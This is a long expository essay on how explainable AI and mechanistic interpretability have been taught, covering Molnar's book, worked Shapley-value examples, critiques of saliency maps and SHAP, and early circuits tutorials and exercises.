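In the third edition's *Methods Overview*, Molnar calls interpretability a fuzzy concept and advises readers to embrace the fuzziness. He also describes a pattern common to the model-agnostic methods, taken from Scholbeck and colleagues (2020), in which an analyst samples some data, changes it, gets the model's predictions and aggregates the results. To calculate permutation feature importance, for example, an analyst might take a sample of loan applicants, shuffle their debt figures, run the model again and measure how much its error grows. Because this description covers a dozen methods, it is closer to codification in Zuckerman and Merton's sense than a list of chapters is, but it doesn't predict when the procedure will give a good explanation.

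An author can also keep a chapter on a method while losing confidence in it. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar warns that LIME and SHAP are themselves a kind of model on top of the model, so they may not be suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions. Both are still in common use. Bank Underground's post *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), which discusses how one of their key assumptions distorts explanations, names them as common examples of explainability methods.

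### A chapter worked through: Shapley values

Molnar organises most of his method chapters the same way. He summarises the method, explains it without mathematics, sets out the theory, applies it to real data, discusses its strengths and limitations, and lists software. A teacher can assign one chapter without the others, and a student who has read one knows where to find each part of the next.

*Shapley Values* begins with a model that predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment, when its average prediction is €310,000. The explanation might be that a nearby park adds €30,000, the floor area adds €10,000, the storey makes no difference and a ban on cats subtracts €50,000. These add up to the gap of −€10,000. The method comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide a payout among players. Here the players are the apartment's features and the payout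 is the gap.

The score of feature j is

φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ]

where p is the number of features and S runs over every set of features that leaves out j. To find val(S), the analyst keeps the case's own values for the features in S, fills in the others with values drawn from the data, averages the predictions and subtracts the overall average. The difference in the second bracket is what feature j adds to the set.

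To illustrate the calculation, suppose a bank's model predicts default from only two features, whether an applicant has missed payments and whether she has high debt. It predicts a 4% risk for people with neither, 8% for high debt alone, 12% for missed payments alone and 32% for both. The four groups are the same size, so the average prediction is 14%. The prediction for an applicant with both problems is 18 percentage points above that average, and the analyst has to divide this gap between the two features.

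1. With only her missed payments known, half of the possible cases have high debt, so the average prediction is (12 + 32) / 2 = 22%.
2. With only her high debt known, it is (8 + 32) / 2 = 20%.
3. Missed payments therefore add 22 − 14 = 8 points when they come first and 32 − 20 = 12 when they come after debt. The average is 10.
4. High debt adds 20 − 14 = 6 points when it comes first and 32 − 22 = 10 when it comes after missed payments. The average is 8.

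The formula gives each order a weight of one half, so the scores are 10 and 8, which add up to 18. The order matters because the two problems together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and averaging over the orders divides the excess between them.

Shapley values are the only attribution method with all four of the following properties, which Molnar says can count as a definition of a fair payout:

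- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.
- **Symmetry:** two features that contribute equally to every set get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the prediction scores zero.
- **Additivity:** if a model averages the predictions of many decision trees, an analyst can compute the scores for each tree and average those.

LIME doesn't guarantee that its weights add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. But a LIME explanation can mention just a few features, while Shapley values are harder for lay readers to use because they normally divide the credit among all the features.

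The time needed for the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features, since p features form 2<sup>p</sup> sets. In practice analysts estimate the scores by sampling, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed in 2014. The analysts draw another customer at random and mix that customer's feature values with the applicant's to make two hybrids, which Molnar compares to Frankenstein's monster. The hybrids are identical except that one has the applicant's value for the feature in question and the other has the customer's. The analysts record the difference between the two predictions, repeat this many times and average the results.

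For a linear model, each feature's score can be calculated directly as its weight times the difference between its value and the average value. If each missed payment adds 2 points to the risk, and the applicant has missed five when the average is one, the score is 2 × (5 − 1) = 8. Molnar uses this case to show how the categories overlap, since the same numbers come from reading a simple model directly and from a method that people usually class as model-agnostic.

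### How correlated features mislead

In version 0.7, three months before he called the book finished, Molnar updated the Shapley chapter to include the drawback that the features have to be independent. The features in the example above were independent. Suppose instead that half of the bank's customers have both problems and half have neither. The bank has never seen a customer with only one of them, so its data don't determine what a model should predict for such a person, and two models that agree on every real customer could still give that person different predictions.

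| Model | Neither | High debt only | Missed payments only | Both | Score for missed payments | Score for high debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 8% | 12% | 32% | 8 | 6 |
| B | 4% | 2% | 30% | 32% | 14 | 0 |

The average prediction for real customers is now 18% in both models, leaving 14 points to explain. To compute val for missed payments alone, the analyst fills in the debt figure from a random customer, and half the time this produces someone with missed payments and no debt. Model A predicts 12% for that imaginary person and model B predicts 30%, so an applicant would learn from model A that her debt mattered nearly as much as her missed payments, and from model B that it didn't matter at all.

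Both sets of scores are arguably true descriptions of the two models, because the models do treat these imaginary customers differently. But the bank can't tell from its records which model is closer to the truth about such people. If it reads the scores as evidence about what leads to default, it is relying on predictions that no data support. Real correlations are rarely perfect, and the problem shrinks as the data include more of the unusual combinations.

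One fix is to fill in the missing feature only from customers who resemble the applicant, which statisticians call conditional sampling. In the example, anyone who shares her missed payments also shares her debt, so each feature alone gives 32%, and each gets a score of 7 under either model. This removes the imaginary customers, but debt would get 7 points even if the model ignored it, because debt is a perfect sign of missed payments. Molnar also notes an objection from Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) that scores computed this way violate the symmetry property. He suggests giving correlated features one joint score, which avoids the problem, but the applicant can no longer see which of the two mattered.

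The same weakness affects permutation feature importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. In a Typeshare post, Molnar gives a 100 kg baby as an example of the impossible cases these methods can create. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of course slides from SLDS LMU in Munich, uses height and shoe size to make the same point. Less than three weeks before adding the warning about Shapley values, Molnar had added accumulated local effects plots, which are meant to work with correlated features too. From version 0.7, the book therefore contained both the warning and an alternative to partial dependence plots. Version 0.5, from three months earlier, covered Shapley values but included neither.

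Shapley values also depend on the data the analyst compares with. In Molnar's example, a model gives a male Adelie penguin only a 21% probability of being female. Bill length contributes most to this prediction when the penguin is compared with all three species in the data, but body weight contributes most when it is compared only with other Adelies. A positive Shapley value also doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction, so Molnar now advises readers to look at ceteris paribus plots as well. These plots, one of two methods he added in 2025, show how one prediction changes as a single feature varies.

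### The reversed cancer data

Molnar told Leanpub that he had disliked writing after his master's thesis because he worried about publishing something wrong. In 2018 he added a missing square to a formula for feature interaction in the book, and in 2022 he listed two corrections to a single formula in the chapter on linear models.

A more serious mistake concerned the data set on risk factors for cervical cancer, one of the book's main examples, which was already in version 1.0. In 2022 Molnar reported that the book's logistic regression predicted the class "Healthy", but he had interpreted its weights as if it predicted "Cancer". He corrected the signs. For the third edition he found that he had coded the outcome wrongly, which reversed all the interpretations, so a factor that raised the predicted risk would have looked protective. He replaced the data with measurements of penguins, which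 he considered more accessible and less sensitive.

The methods were unaffected, and a reader could still learn from the reversed examples how to compute and read a plot. But the examples stayed in a widely used book for six years after version 1.0, which is more troubling. Some readers may have noticed, but many must have read a reversed medical explanation and found it reasonable. Similar small slips remain. In the third edition's Shapley chapter, Molnar describes a day with 4,945 predicted bicycle rentals as below the average of 4,524. That slip is unlikely to mislead anyone because both numbers are on the page, whereas few readers would know which direction to expect for medical risk factors.

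### The printed books

Patrick Hall and Navdeep Gill's short e-book *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability* came out in 2018, before Molnar's version 1.0. Both worked at the software company H2O.ai and wrote for data scientists, especially in industries such as banking, insurance and healthcare that may have to justify their models. The second edition, published in October 2019, combines a taxonomy and common techniques with material on fairness and finding errors. It puts less emphasis than the first on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

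Wojciech Samek and colleagues edited *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2019), a collection on deep networks that is more for researchers than for beginners. Przemysław Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski's *Explanatory Model Analysis* (2021) is much closer in scope to Molnar's book. They teach analysts to examine predictive models of tabular data, and they included ceteris paribus plots four years before Molnar did.

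Serg Masís published *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python* in March 2021 for data scientists, developers and data stewards who have to explain AI systems at work. Readers need a solid grasp of Python. Masís builds most chapters around a practical task, such as predicting flight delays or checking a system that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. About a third of the book covers changing models rather than explaining them, for example by reducing bias or forcing a prediction to rise steadily with one input.

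The overlap between Masís's and Molnar's books is good evidence for a canon. At least ten of the 15 model-agnostic methods with chapters in Molnar's third edition also appear in the contents of Masís's first edition, including LIME, SHAP, anchors, counterfactual explanations and accumulated local effects. Software may partly explain the overlap, since an author who teaches with working code will favour methods that already have a good package. Demand for SHAP was strong enough that Molnar (2023) gave it a whole book, *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, although it takes up only one chapter in his main book.

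Masís (2023) also kept most of his material in the second edition of *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python*, published in October 2023. Thirteen of the 14 chapter titles stayed the same or changed only slightly. In the chapter list, a chapter on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, replaced the introductory chapter on feature importance.

### Language models and the inside of networks

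Molnar wrote in 2019 that his book focused on tabular data, with less on images and language. Most of the methods he chose are also model-agnostic, so by the definition in his *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* they cannot look inside a model. By August 2023 he had removed the mention of tabular data as a focus from his summary of *Interpretable Machine Learning* and instead announced methods for deep neural networks (Molnar, 2023).

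Five of the third edition's 26 method chapters are about neural networks, and two of these, on learned features and concepts, cover what a network represents internally. Molnar lists no chapter on language models. In the second edition, the chapter *Learned Features* is almost entirely about image networks. Its text example is a 2015 study by Karpathy and colleagues of a recurrent network, an older design, that reads text one character at a time. One of the network's neurons became active at an opening bracket and switched off at the closing one.

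The same chapter does introduce a problem that later became central to mechanistic interpretability, namely whether the separate parts of a network stand for separate concepts. Molnar explains Network Dissection, a 2017 method by Bau, Zhou and colleagues for testing this on image networks. They collected 60,000 images in which people had labeled over 1,000 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern across the image, they marked the areas with the strongest 0.5% of activations. They then divided the area where these marks overlapped a concept by the total area covered by either. If the result was above 0.04, they called the channel a detector of that concept.

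That threshold is low. Suppose a channel's strongest activations cover 100 pixels, dogs cover another 100, and 8 pixels are in both. The score is 8 / 192, or about 0.042, so the channel counts as a dog detector although 92% of its strongest activations lie outside the dogs. Even so, in one layer of the VGG network, 193 of 512 channels matched no concept. In the whole network, 95 channels detected dogs.

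Bau, Zhou and colleagues also replaced the channels of one layer with mixtures of them, chosen so that the network performed equally well. Fewer mixtures than original channels matched a concept, so the original channels were better units for interpretation than arbitrary combinations, but they were still far from representing one concept each. Molnar warns that pictures of what neurons respond to can create an illusion of understanding, because the channels interact in complex ways and we can't interpret them in isolation.

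In *Methods Overview*, Molnar says people have no chance of following the exact path from input to prediction through millions of multiplications. Mechanistic researchers, however, try to follow at least parts of it. His list of methods for neural networks includes neither circuits nor sparse autoencoders. His rule about established methods may explain why sparse autoencoders are missing in 2025, but it can't explain the near absence of language models, which Masís had covered in 2023. Manning's textbook *Interpretable AI* also goes further in this direction. Its third part, *Interpreting model representations*, has material on networks for language understanding and on what their hidden layers represent.

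Molnar has continued to work on tabular data. In *Christoph Molnar*, he says his current project is a book on tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on millions of data sets and then make predictions on a new one without further training.

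## Later tests of the explanation methods that surveys and books taught

Researchers were testing the standard explanation methods while others were still writing surveys of them. The best-known test of saliency maps appeared in October 2018, the same year as the first large general surveys of explainable AI. A widely read argument against post-hoc explanation followed a month later. Both came out before Molnar called his book finished in February 2019.

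### Saliency maps of untrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image, produces pictures strikingly similar to saliency maps. An edge detector uses no trained model, so its output can't explain what a model has learned. A saliency map can therefore look persuasive, for instance by highlighting the bird in a picture of a bird, without explaining the model. The researchers proposed two tests that don't rely on how convincing a map looks.

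In the first test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the input. After each step they compared the new map with the original. For Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, this took 17 steps. In the second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a handwritten 0 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images. If a method produces similar maps for this network and a properly trained one, its maps can't be showing how the properly trained network connects images with labels.

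The simplest method tested, the gradient, measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation does nearly the same calculation but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer and highlights broader regions. The gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM, and the maps from both barely changed even when every weight was random.

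Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave mixed results. The outline of the bird was still visible after several steps of randomisation, and the maps stayed similar by measures that ignored the sign of each score. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline survives because the method roughly multiplies each pixel by its gradient. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the network has learned.

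Researchers had already disagreed about the signs. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reported that random and trained networks produced visually and quantitatively similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, who co-designed integrated gradients, replied in June 2018 with *A Note about*, which showed that their method passes the weight test if the signs are kept. The October paper reports results with and without the signs, and Adebayo and colleagues describe it as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

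### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the images used. If an image contains only a single digit, a good saliency map of a trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may well do the same, in which case the similarity between the maps is weak evidence about the method.

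Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct saliency map was known. In one, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some images of digits, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed visibly from that of a random network. The method also worked on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on it, but they argued that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate one saliency method from another.

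Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that these tests can reward uninformative methods and penalise faithful ones. A method that produced pure noise would score extremely well, because the test rewards low similarity between maps made before and after randomisation, and two unrelated patches of noise have no correlation. A faithful method should produce maps that stay partly the same. If the lower layers of a network discard information about the surface of a lake, randomising the upper layers can't restore it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after.

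Binder and colleagues also blurred the parts of each image that a map scored highest and measured how the prediction changed. If the map is faithful, blurring those parts should affect the prediction most. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients on this test, although it had done worse than both when the weights were randomised. Blurring has its own weakness because it creates images unlike those the network was trained on. So neither ranking is enough to show which method is best, and someone who relies on only one of the tests may reject a useful method.

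### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argued against using post-hoc explanations for decisions such as bail and medical treatment in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in a journal in 2019). She recommended models that are readable from the start, such as a short list of rules.

Rudin first disputed the belief that readable models must be less accurate. She argued that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful measurements. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements. She also cites COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more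 than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is equally accurate.

Rudin's second argument is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. It can also match the model's answers while misdescribing how the model reaches them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that criminal history and age are correlated with race, so a system using only those two would produce the same pattern.

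She added that explanations can leave out too much. In one example, the map showing why an image might contain a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map showing why it might contain a flute. Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. If a clerk has a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 factors, independently of the others, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

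Rudin's argument is about high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also distinguishes between high and low stakes. It accepts that machine learning was developed for low-stakes uses such as online advertising, and contrasts these with Google's decision during the 2018 California wildfires to replace the government's air quality index with an outside company's black box model.

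One answer to Rudin is that complex models are often more accurate. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, give this as the reason for so much interest in post-hoc methods. But their results on tabular data favour Rudin. Their logistic regression was right 74% of the time when predicting which loan applicants in a German data set were poor risks, and their neural network 70%. On a COMPAS data set, both were right 84% of the time. These results don't cover photographs or language, where Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains. She thinks researchers can build some forms of interpretability into those models too.

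Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong can also be disputed, because LIME imitates a model only near one case and can be accurate there without matching the model everywhere. This answers her argument about replacing the model but not her argument about race, because matching the model's answers near one case still doesn't show which inputs it used. A more practical reply is that many people who need explanations can't choose the model. A defendant or an outside auditor, for example, has to work with whatever system the court bought. Rudin recognised that companies profit from secrecy, and she saw policy as the only way round that.

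### How data scientists read the charts

Rudin's proposal works only if people understand readable models. In April 2020, two years after the first large surveys, *Interpreting Interpretability* by Kaur, Nori and colleagues compared SHAP with a type of readable model, the generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate contribution from each input, so an analyst can draw each contribution as a curve. The GAM was about as accurate (90.7%) as the more complex model that SHAP explained (90.4%).

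Researchers gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant worked with either SHAP or a GAM. The researchers had planted several faults in the data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, so that the charts showed a sudden jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed something wrong, but another participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Only one of the 11 noticed that three categories of federal employee were really the same category. On average, participants found 2.5 of six issues, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

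That participant was using a GAM, so a readable model does not prevent careless reading. But a follow-up survey of 197 people gives some evidence for Rudin's side. Those who saw GAM charts answered more questions correctly than those who saw SHAP charts, and found the work less demanding.

Kaur and colleagues rearranged the input names on the charts shown to about half of the participants, so that the least important inputs looked most important. People who saw these nonsensical charts had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions than the others and rated the model about as ready for use. Over two-thirds of all participants leaned towards using it. They probably took less care over a survey with a $20 gift card than they would over a real decision, and they couldn't explore the data themselves. But few could accurately describe what the charts showed,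 even though the researchers had given them a tutorial.

### When two methods disagree

An analyst could try to catch a misleading explanation by running a second method. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared whether the methods picked the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs, but didn't mind if the scores themselves differed.

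The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose one method ranks a loan applicant's missed payments first, her debts second and her age third, while another ranks missed payments first, income second and debts third. Two of the top three inputs appear in both lists, so "feature agreement" is 2/3. Only missed payments has the same position in both, so "rank agreement" is 1/3.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news text and photographs. On the news text, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of only 0.001 when they scored individual pixels.

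Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Suppose a bank's model adds 5 percentage points of risk for each missed payment and 1 point for each £1,000 of debt, and an applicant has three missed payments and £20,000 of debt. The gradient is 5 for missed payments and 1 for debt, which puts missed payments first. A related method multiplies each gradient by the input's value and gives 15 and 20, which puts debt first. The gradient shows the effect of a small change in an input, while the related method shows how much each input adds to the total. Krishna and colleagues found strong disagreement between these two methods on their tabular data.

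The analyst therefore has to know which question each method answers, and few people in the study seem to have chosen on that basis. When shown pairs of conflicting explanations, participants picked SHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it and gradient-times-input in 7% of its pairs. Their reasons included a method's theory or how recent it was, their own intuition about the case, and a habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their daily work, seven used personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve them. Krishna and colleagues report these 12 people as 86%, a high percentage from a small group.

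*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different explanation methods agree about it more often. It takes no side on whether such explanations are valuable and treats them as one signal among several for finding faults. Two methods that agree can still both mislead the analyst, though more agreement may be convenient.

### A theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients

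*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in December 2022, four years after the first large surveys. It proves that attribution scores from SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most common methods, do not in general guarantee that a user can predict better than by guessing how the model would respond if an input changed.

The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Completeness, which Molnar calls efficiency, means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for some comparison data. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. People usually present these properties as strengths.

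The proof needs two further conditions. First, the input must be able to vary around the case in question, and the comparison data must include cases outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the model must come from a family flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and quite differently outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

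A model with a single input shows why the scores fail. Suppose an applicant owes £20,000, and the comparison data contain equal numbers of customers who owe £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000. Because the model has only one input, completeness requires that input's score to equal the applicant's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk.

| Model | Risk at £10,000 | Risk at £20,000 | Risk at £30,000 | Average | Score for debt | Effect of slightly more debt |
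|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 | Raises risk |
| B | 40% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 0 | Lowers risk |
| C | 5% | 30% | 25% | 20% | +10 | Raises risk |

Models A and B have the same score but respond to extra debt in opposite ways. Model C can match model A for debts between £15,000 and £25,000 and still have a different score, because it treats customers with debts far outside that range differently. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that debt is irrelevant.

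Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who applies some rule to the score, such as "if it is positive, more debt raises the risk". The rate of correct detections she can guarantee across all the possible models is never higher than the rate of false alarms she has to risk, so she could do as well by tossing a coin. This worst-case result doesn't imply that every SHAP score misleads. If she knows that the bank's model is nearly linear, she can rule out models like C.

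They tested the methods on ordinary models by training ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, perhaps because they examine the model's behavior near the input being explained. On images, every method was close to guessing.

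Researchers have used SHAP scores in important work to infer what a change in an input would do, although Molnar's book warns readers against this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. A defender of SHAP can still argue that its scores divide up a prediction correctly.

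Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. To find out whether it reacts to one input, an analyst can try random values near the case in question and see whether the output changes. Suppose the output, on a scale from 0 to 1, can't change faster than the input, and the analyst wants to detect a change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. The chance of missing it after n tries is then at most (1 − 2 × 0.01 / 0.05)<sup>n</sup>, or 0.6<sup>n</sup>, which is about 8% after five tries. The number of tries needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten inputs. That is practical for a small model that uses tabular data, but testing every pixel in a photograph this way is infeasible.

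### Warnings and new routines

LIME and SHAP remained standard material despite these results. Molnar kept both in his 2025 edition, though he concedes part of Rudin's point by cautioning readers about using them to justify high-stakes decisions. In a co-authored paper on the pitfalls of model-agnostic methods, he also keeps the methods and explains how to avoid misusing them.

Guided backpropagation's reputation suffered most, and reviews repeated the criticism of it more readily than Yona and Greenfeld's reply. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a critical review, notes that only two of the methods in the 2018 study fully passed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) explains both randomisation tests and describes guided backpropagation as independent of the model, although Yona and Greenfeld had shown three years earlier that this finding depends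 on the task.

The randomisation tests have become standard. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that locate objects in pictures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the weight test on a new image classifier, finds that its maps change a great deal, and treats this as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion doesn't follow, because Binder and colleagues had shown in 2022 that noise would pass the same test.

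The theorem about SHAP also holds for current neural networks, which are at least as flexible as it requires. Rudin's claim about accuracy has held up on the tabular datasets where these researchers tested it, but is much less certain for images and text. The methods of explainable AI stayed in use after failing important tests, and textbooks now describe more carefully what readers can infer from them.

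## Tutorials, exercises and the first list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability

People learned explainable AI mainly from surveys and books. Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability started instead with web articles, forum posts, videos and programming exercises, mostly made by people doing the research at the time. Little of this material came from universities or conventional journals.

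### The Circuits articles

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Circuits series in March 2020. All six of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. The journal *Distill* published the series in an experimental format, which its editors likened to a mixture of Twitter thread, workshop and essay collection. Authors already in the series decided which new articles to accept. Anyone could join the discussion on Slack and ask for a small project. The editors told readers to treat the nine articles as exploratory, early-stage research.

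Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that the basic units of a neural network are features, which correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different models. They patterned these on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's last claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, but Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also fail.

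The evidence came mostly from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in it detect curves. For example, they generated images that strongly activate such a neuron, and the images contained curves. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation started responding. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original.

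Other neurons were harder to interpret. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, a researcher has 25 possible connections to disentangle instead of one. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks mix features this way because it saves space, and called the phenomenon superposition. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron for cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network can still distinguish the two as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. A layer with *n* neurons can have only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

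The claim that different models learn similar features had the weakest support. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image networks, and called this evidence anecdotal.

Olah and colleagues compared interpretability with the fields Kuhn described as lacking a paradigm, since researchers didn't agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge the results. Their text, which included a glossary, was the first that many newcomers read, so they learned from it that the field was unsettled. Olah and colleagues hoped that studying circuits would give the field a firmer basis, because someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

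### Language models without their neurons

In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied this approach to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published on the company's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They studied transformers with at most two layers, keeping only the attention heads and removing the MLP layers, which are blocks of neurons that process the information at each position in the text.

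In a transformer, each position has a list of numbers, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Every head reads from these lists and adds its output to them. The final list is therefore a sum, and a researcher can work out what each part of the model contributed. The output of one head at position i is

h<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> W<sub>O</sub>W<sub>V</sub> x<sub>j</sub>

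where x<sub>j</sub> is the list of numbers at position j and A<sub>ij</sub> is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The matrices W<sub>O</sub> and W<sub>V</sub> determine what the head copies. Two other matrices, W<sub>Q</sub> and W<sub>K</sub>, determine the attention shares. This means a researcher can study where a head looks separately from what it moves.

Elhage and colleagues then added one layer at a time. A model with no attention layers sees only the current word, so the best it can do is learn which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, an attention head can also use an earlier word. It learns what they call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier A makes C more likely after B.

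Skip-trigrams have a built-in flaw. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" also makes "bay" more likely after "keep … in", because what it adds when it attends to "keep" depends only on "keep". Heads can work together in a two-layer model, where induction heads first appear. These heads continue a repeated sequence.

The word "circuit" had changed its meaning in less than two years. For Olah and colleagues, a circuit consisted of features and the weights between them. Elhage and colleagues described a query-key circuit and an output-value circuit within a single head, each a product of matrices, and didn't need to identify any features first. In 2022 Redwood Research used the word for a group of 26 heads that handle indirect object identification. These uses are compatible, but someone who had learned the word from *Zoom In* would have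 had to learn the later ones separately.

Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a language model's parameters, and called this a major weakness. A student who mastered the paper would understand some very small models thoroughly but would still have no method for analysing most of a full-sized one.

The paper is also hard to read. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote it, calls it "very long and dense and at times confusing" in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a three-hour recording in which he reads it and comments on which parts he thinks hold up. Anthropic's researchers had released their own informal videos. In *Transformer Circuit Videos*, they ask viewers to treat them like talks on early results at a group meeting and warn that errors are very possible.

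### Writing the weights by hand

Anthropic's researchers also published a set of exercises with answers on the Transformer Circuits Thread. The student writes out matrices that make attention heads do a particular job. The researchers had found that doing this stopped them from glossing over things they didn't understand.

In the first exercise, two heads in successive layers each look one word back, and the student has to make them carry information from the previous word and some from two words back. Each head can move four numbers at a time. The first copies four numbers from the previous word into an empty part of the residual stream. The second copies three more numbers from the previous word, plus one that the first head had moved there from two words back. Seven of the eight numbers therefore come from the previous word and one from two words back. The exercise shows that one head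 can take part in several jobs, so labelling it by its most obvious job may be misleading.

The next exercise is to build an induction head by copying positions. Suppose "Ada" is the 40th word of a text, "Brandt" is the 41st, and "Ada" comes up again later. A first head finds the earlier "Ada" and copies its position, 40, to the later one. A second head adds one and attends to position 41, which is "Brandt". In the method usually taught, the earlier head instead marks each word with the word before it.

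The addition works because the model can store position n as pairs of numbers (cos αn, sin αn), which are points on a circle. A matrix can rotate each point by its angle α, which gives the pair for n + 1. This method fails in models whose heads cannot copy positions, and the last exercise covers the usual method for those models. A student who completes both exercises learns that two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so observing that a model continues repeated text isn't enough to show how it does so.

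### Nanda's guide and his 200 problems

Nanda turned this research into a programme for beginners in December 2022 by writing a long glossary, a getting-started guide and a list of research problems, all of which refer to one another. In the guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), he apologises for linking mostly to his own work and explains that few other people were making teaching material for the field.

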